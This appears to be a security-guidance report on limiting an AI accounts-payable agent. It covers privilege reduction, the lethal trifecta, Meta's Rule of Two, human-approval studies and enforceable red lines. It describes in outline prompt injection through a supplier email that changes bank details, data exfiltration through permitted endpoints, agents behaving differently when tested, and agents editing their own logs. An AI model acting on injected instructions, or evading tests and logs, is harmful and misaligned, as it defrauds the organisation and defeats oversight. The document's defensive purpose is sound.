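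**When an agent processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to no more than that person's.** David C recommends this rule, which came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either.

A supplier is allowed to send the company an invoice or ask it to update a bank account, but not to edit the company's records. After reading the supplier's email, the accounts-payable agent could therefore only pass on the invoice and the request. An employee, or a separate agent that never sees the email, would take any further action, such as editing the records. If the prompt contains emails from several suppliers, the agent should have only the privileges they all share. Otherwise, one supplier's email could affect another's payment.

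This rule would stop the thief's email described earlier, even if the thief had broken into the supplier's real mailbox, because the supplier can't edit records either. But the agent could no longer do half of its job by itself.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can hide an instruction in the content that gets the agent to send the data out. Willison doesn't accept filters as a substitute for removing one of the three, because vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks and he considers that a failing grade in web security.

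Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that external communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove. He gives the example of Lockdown Mode, a setting that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests, so an injected instruction can still distort an answer but has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Organisations have to check such limits carefully. By default, Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses. However, security researchers found that these included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account and receive files.

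The accounts-payable agent reads confidential contracts and outsiders' emails, but it has no tool for sending messages. If the company also blocked unnecessary network connections, the agent would avoid the trifecta. But the thief's email could still make it change a supplier's account number. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft.

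**Allow no more than two of three risky properties.** Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to agents that change things. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a job requires all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the organisation must have another reliable way to check them.

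The accounts-payable agent has all three properties. The company could remove any one of them, but only one option suits the job.

| Property removed | How the agent would work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads emails only from known suppliers | A thief may have broken into a supplier's mailbox |
| Access to sensitive systems and data | It works on a test copy of the finance system | It cannot prepare real payments |
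| Unsupervised changes | An employee approves its changes before they take effect | The employee may approve them without checking |

Willison praised the rule when it appeared, but soon found a flaw. Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrustworthy input and can change things but has no access to private data. Willison points out that this combination can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads outsiders' emails and manages a warehouse's delivery slots might have no access to confidential data, but a malicious email could make it cancel every delivery.

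Evoke Security (2025) objects that requiring approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail to check. Meta itself warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. The company also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excess privileges, and should supplement least privilege rather than replace it.

For an agent that handles payments, reducing its privileges to the sender's gives the most protection because it prevents both data theft and harmful changes. The Rule of Two is more useful as a quick check that a security team could run across many agents to find the ones that need a closer look.

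### When should a person be involved?

Turner describes the NCSC's three levels of human involvement. An organisation can choose a different level for each action instead of one for the whole agent.

| Level | What people do | Example from the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | Changing a supplier's account number |
| Human on the loop | Watch the agent and intervene if necessary | Drafting payments that wait until Friday |
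| Human out of the loop | Do not review the action | Comparing an invoice with a purchase order |

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if there is time to intervene. Draft payments wait for days, so a member of the finance team can check them and remove any that look suspicious. At PocketOS, nobody had time to intervene. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, raises a similar concern about agents that compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously. For actions this fast, the organisation needs to require approval in advance or set a technical limit.

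An organisation can limit what an agent does even when nobody reviews its actions. The accounts-payable agent, for example, could compare invoices without supervision but have no access to the payroll. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technically enforced controls and named people responsible for what the agent does.

### Does human approval work?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, though most are probably harmless.

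A better test is whether people notice a request they should refuse. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

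| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked by only 0.6 percentage points. Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

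These results probably understate how careful employees would be at work, because the testers' own projects were not at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study when it made the automated check the default. Its data from real use are consistent with the study's results. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But this comparison wasn't an experiment, so the people who used manual approval may have been doing different work.

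Users can also get tired of approval requests and turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. An organisation that relies on approval should therefore control this setting itself.

The automated check is useful, but it can't enforce a red line on its own. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. After Anthropic improved it, it still missed 7% of the artificial attacks in a test by the safety company Apollo Research. In a stress test, an earlier version missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The tests used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

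The check did better against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack newer Claude models running with the check, and none succeeded. However, the testers had refined their attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the newer ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would stop attackers who adapt.

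Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that human review is not working as a meaningful safety control. The evidence supports this for streams of routine requests, but people do better in other settings. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, although some may prefer another approach. In the UK test described earlier, a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. ICAEW reports that the investigators considered human review critical to limiting the damage.

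A company should therefore ask for approval rarely and make each request easy to judge. Suppose the accounts-payable agent prepares 1,000 payments a month, 20 of them to payees whose account numbers recently changed. The company could ask an employee to approve only those 20 rather than all 1,000, almost all of which are harmless. Each request should show the old and new account numbers and the email that prompted the change.

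### How to write a line that holds

A red line needs five parts: an observable action, enforcement outside the model, a named owner, a response to a breach and a procedure for exceptions. The table shows a weak and a stronger version of each.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Handle bank details responsibly" | The agent may not change a supplier's account number without an employee's approval |
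| Enforcement | An instruction in the prompt | The finance system rejects the change unless an employee has approved it |
| Owner | "The finance team" | The head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Response to a breach | "Investigate as appropriate" | Block the attempt and alert the owner; if a change gets through, suspend the agent and hold the supplier's payments |
| Exceptions | "Unless urgent" | The finance director may authorise one change for one supplier, and the permission expires that evening |

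**The action** must be something that software can recognise. A spending limit alone is often not enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can continue processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract. The company could prevent this by requiring an approved purchase order for every payment.

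The company has to enforce its red lines throughout the job. Turner reports that the NCSC warns an agent may lose important constraints during a long task, when the software shortens the accumulated text. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but advises against relying on prompts alone. A rule in the finance system still applies if the instruction drops out of the prompt. The company should test the rule by attempting the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials, and repeat the test after every update.

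The agent's owner needs the authority to stop it. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, but a manager whose target is to pay invoices faster shouldn't be the only person who can approve exceptions.

**The response to a breach** should depend on whether the agent succeeded. If the finance system blocks an attempt, the cause may be no more than a misread email. The owner should still review the attempt, since repeated attempts may mean that someone is attacking the agent. If the agent completes a forbidden action, the company should stop the agent and find out why enforcement failed before restarting it.

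**Exceptions** need a procedure because employees will otherwise invent their own, for example by lending the agent a manager's login. OpenAI recommends requiring new permission or stronger approval for sensitive actions, so that what an agent can do doesn't expand unnoticed. The agent may report that it needs an exception, but the person who decides should check the reason independently, because a hijacked agent could give a convincing one.

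### Limits for the accounts-payable agent

To decide where to draw the lines, the company can work out what OpenAI calls the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. With its original permissions, the accounts-payable agent could change the bank details of every supplier. With the limits below, the worst it could do to payments by itself is prepare a batch of wrong drafts, which an employee could still delete.

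The amounts are illustrative, and a company would set its own.

| Forbidden | Allowed with approval | Allowed within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Release a payment | Draft a payment above £10,000, or to an account that changed in the past 30 days | Draft other payments, up to £100,000 a day in total, if the invoice matches an approved purchase order |
| Create a supplier or change payment terms | Change a supplier's account number, after an employee has phoned the number in the contract | Add an invoice number and date to a supplier's record |
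| Open payroll files, personnel files or other mailboxes | Open the contract of a supplier with no invoice due | Read the accounts-payable mailbox and the contracts of suppliers with invoices due |
| Send messages outside the company or open web links | Write a question to a supplier, for an employee to check and send | Report problems to the finance team |
| Change its own permissions, edit logs or decide what needs approval | Use a new tool or a new version of a tool | Use approved tools for up to 50 steps, then stop and report |

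The company can enforce the first column by withholding those permissions from the agent. For the second, the finance system or the harness holds the action until the right person approves it. For the third, ordinary software counts the steps and adds up the payments. The agent may not do anything that isn't listed in the table.

These limits satisfy the Rule of Two only if the person who releases the payments checks them properly, because the agent still reads untrusted emails, sees confidential contracts and drafts payments. A wrong draft does no harm until someone releases it, but an employee who released the whole batch without looking would remove the last check.

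### What evidence should change the limits?

The joint guidance recommends continuous evaluation but doesn't specify how much evidence should change an agent's limits. The NCSC also wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still matches the risk they are willing to accept, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

To widen the limits, a company needs a long run of checked work. Suppose employees check n drafts and find no serious mistakes. If the agent's true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a useful approximation:

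highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the agent drafted 3,000 payments without a serious mistake, which would take three months at 1,000 payments a month, the company could be about 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes was below 1 in 1,000. The company might then raise the £10,000 threshold for ordinary suppliers. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 drafts without a serious mistake, or two and a half years. So a company can rarely collect enough evidence to justify removing a red line around a disastrous action.

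The calculation assumes that future work will resemble past work, so it applies to ordinary mistakes but not attacks. Before widening access that an attacker could exploit, the company should have testers attack the agent and adapt their methods as they learn. It should also give more weight to results from live work than to scores from formal tests, because the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested.

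Much less evidence should be enough to narrow the limits. The company should do so at once if:

- the agent completes a forbidden action;
- its supplier changes the model or adds a tool, until staff have repeated the tests;
- employees start to miss the known errors that the company inserts to test them;
- a similar agent causes a serious incident elsewhere, and the company can't show that its own controls would have prevented it.

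The company should widen one limit at a time, so that it can tell which change caused a problem. Good results should never be a reason to relax the red lines on permissions, logs and approval decisions. An agent that could edit its own logs could alter the evidence the company uses to judge it.

### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but some of their other advice would be unnecessary if everyone followed that rule. They recommend requiring approval from several agents and a person for high-stakes actions, requiring temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and keeping high-risk agents in separate domains. They also recommend increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases.

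One explanation is that the rule is a starting point. In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks. They also want controls to ensure that an agent approved for such tasks "cannot autonomously progress" to riskier ones, though people could still approve it for them.

The agencies don't define "low-risk", so they may instead mean the risk that remains after an organisation has added its controls. Preparing payments is clearly a high-risk task without controls, but it might count as low-risk with the limits in the table. It would still fail the other half of the rule, because no control makes bank details less sensitive.

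Many organisations have already gone further than the literal rule. Adobe uses an agent to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished work. Garner Health has made automated checks the default for all 550 employees. Both examples come from Anthropic, which has no reason to publicise customers whose agents failed.

The agencies have also encouraged more ambitious uses. In September 2026, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post about how defenders can make good use of agents in cyber security. An agent that defends a network will often need access to sensitive systems, so its work would be hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive.

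**The case for a strict line** is that organisations are bad at stopping once they start extending an agent's access. Each extension looks small, and the team that wants it often judges whether the evidence is good enough. A clean record is weak evidence of safety against rare attacks, nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and employees often approve dangerous requests. A strict line also suits organisations that lack the staff to build and test controls. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that the trifecta restricts what agents can safely do much more than people appreciate. He counts invoices as sensitive data and suppliers' documents as untrusted content, and accounts payable involves both.

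**The case for a graduated line** is that going without a controlled agent may not be safe either. A company should compare the agent with its present process, which criminals can also deceive, not with a perfect one. A ban can also lead staff to use AI without the company's knowledge, and the Vercel breach began with an AI product that Vercel had not bought. The strict rule is also less clear than it looks, because two managers could reasonably disagree about whether a task is low-risk.

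The case for the graduated approach is stronger when an organisation can limit and reverse the agent's actions, such as drafting payments. The strict line is better for actions that it can't reverse or whose losses it can't afford, such as releasing large payments, because no realistic trial could show that the agent was safe enough. The graduated approach also depends on enforcement. If the company can't make its finance system reject a forbidden change, it should follow the agencies' rule literally and keep the agent away from suppliers' bank details.
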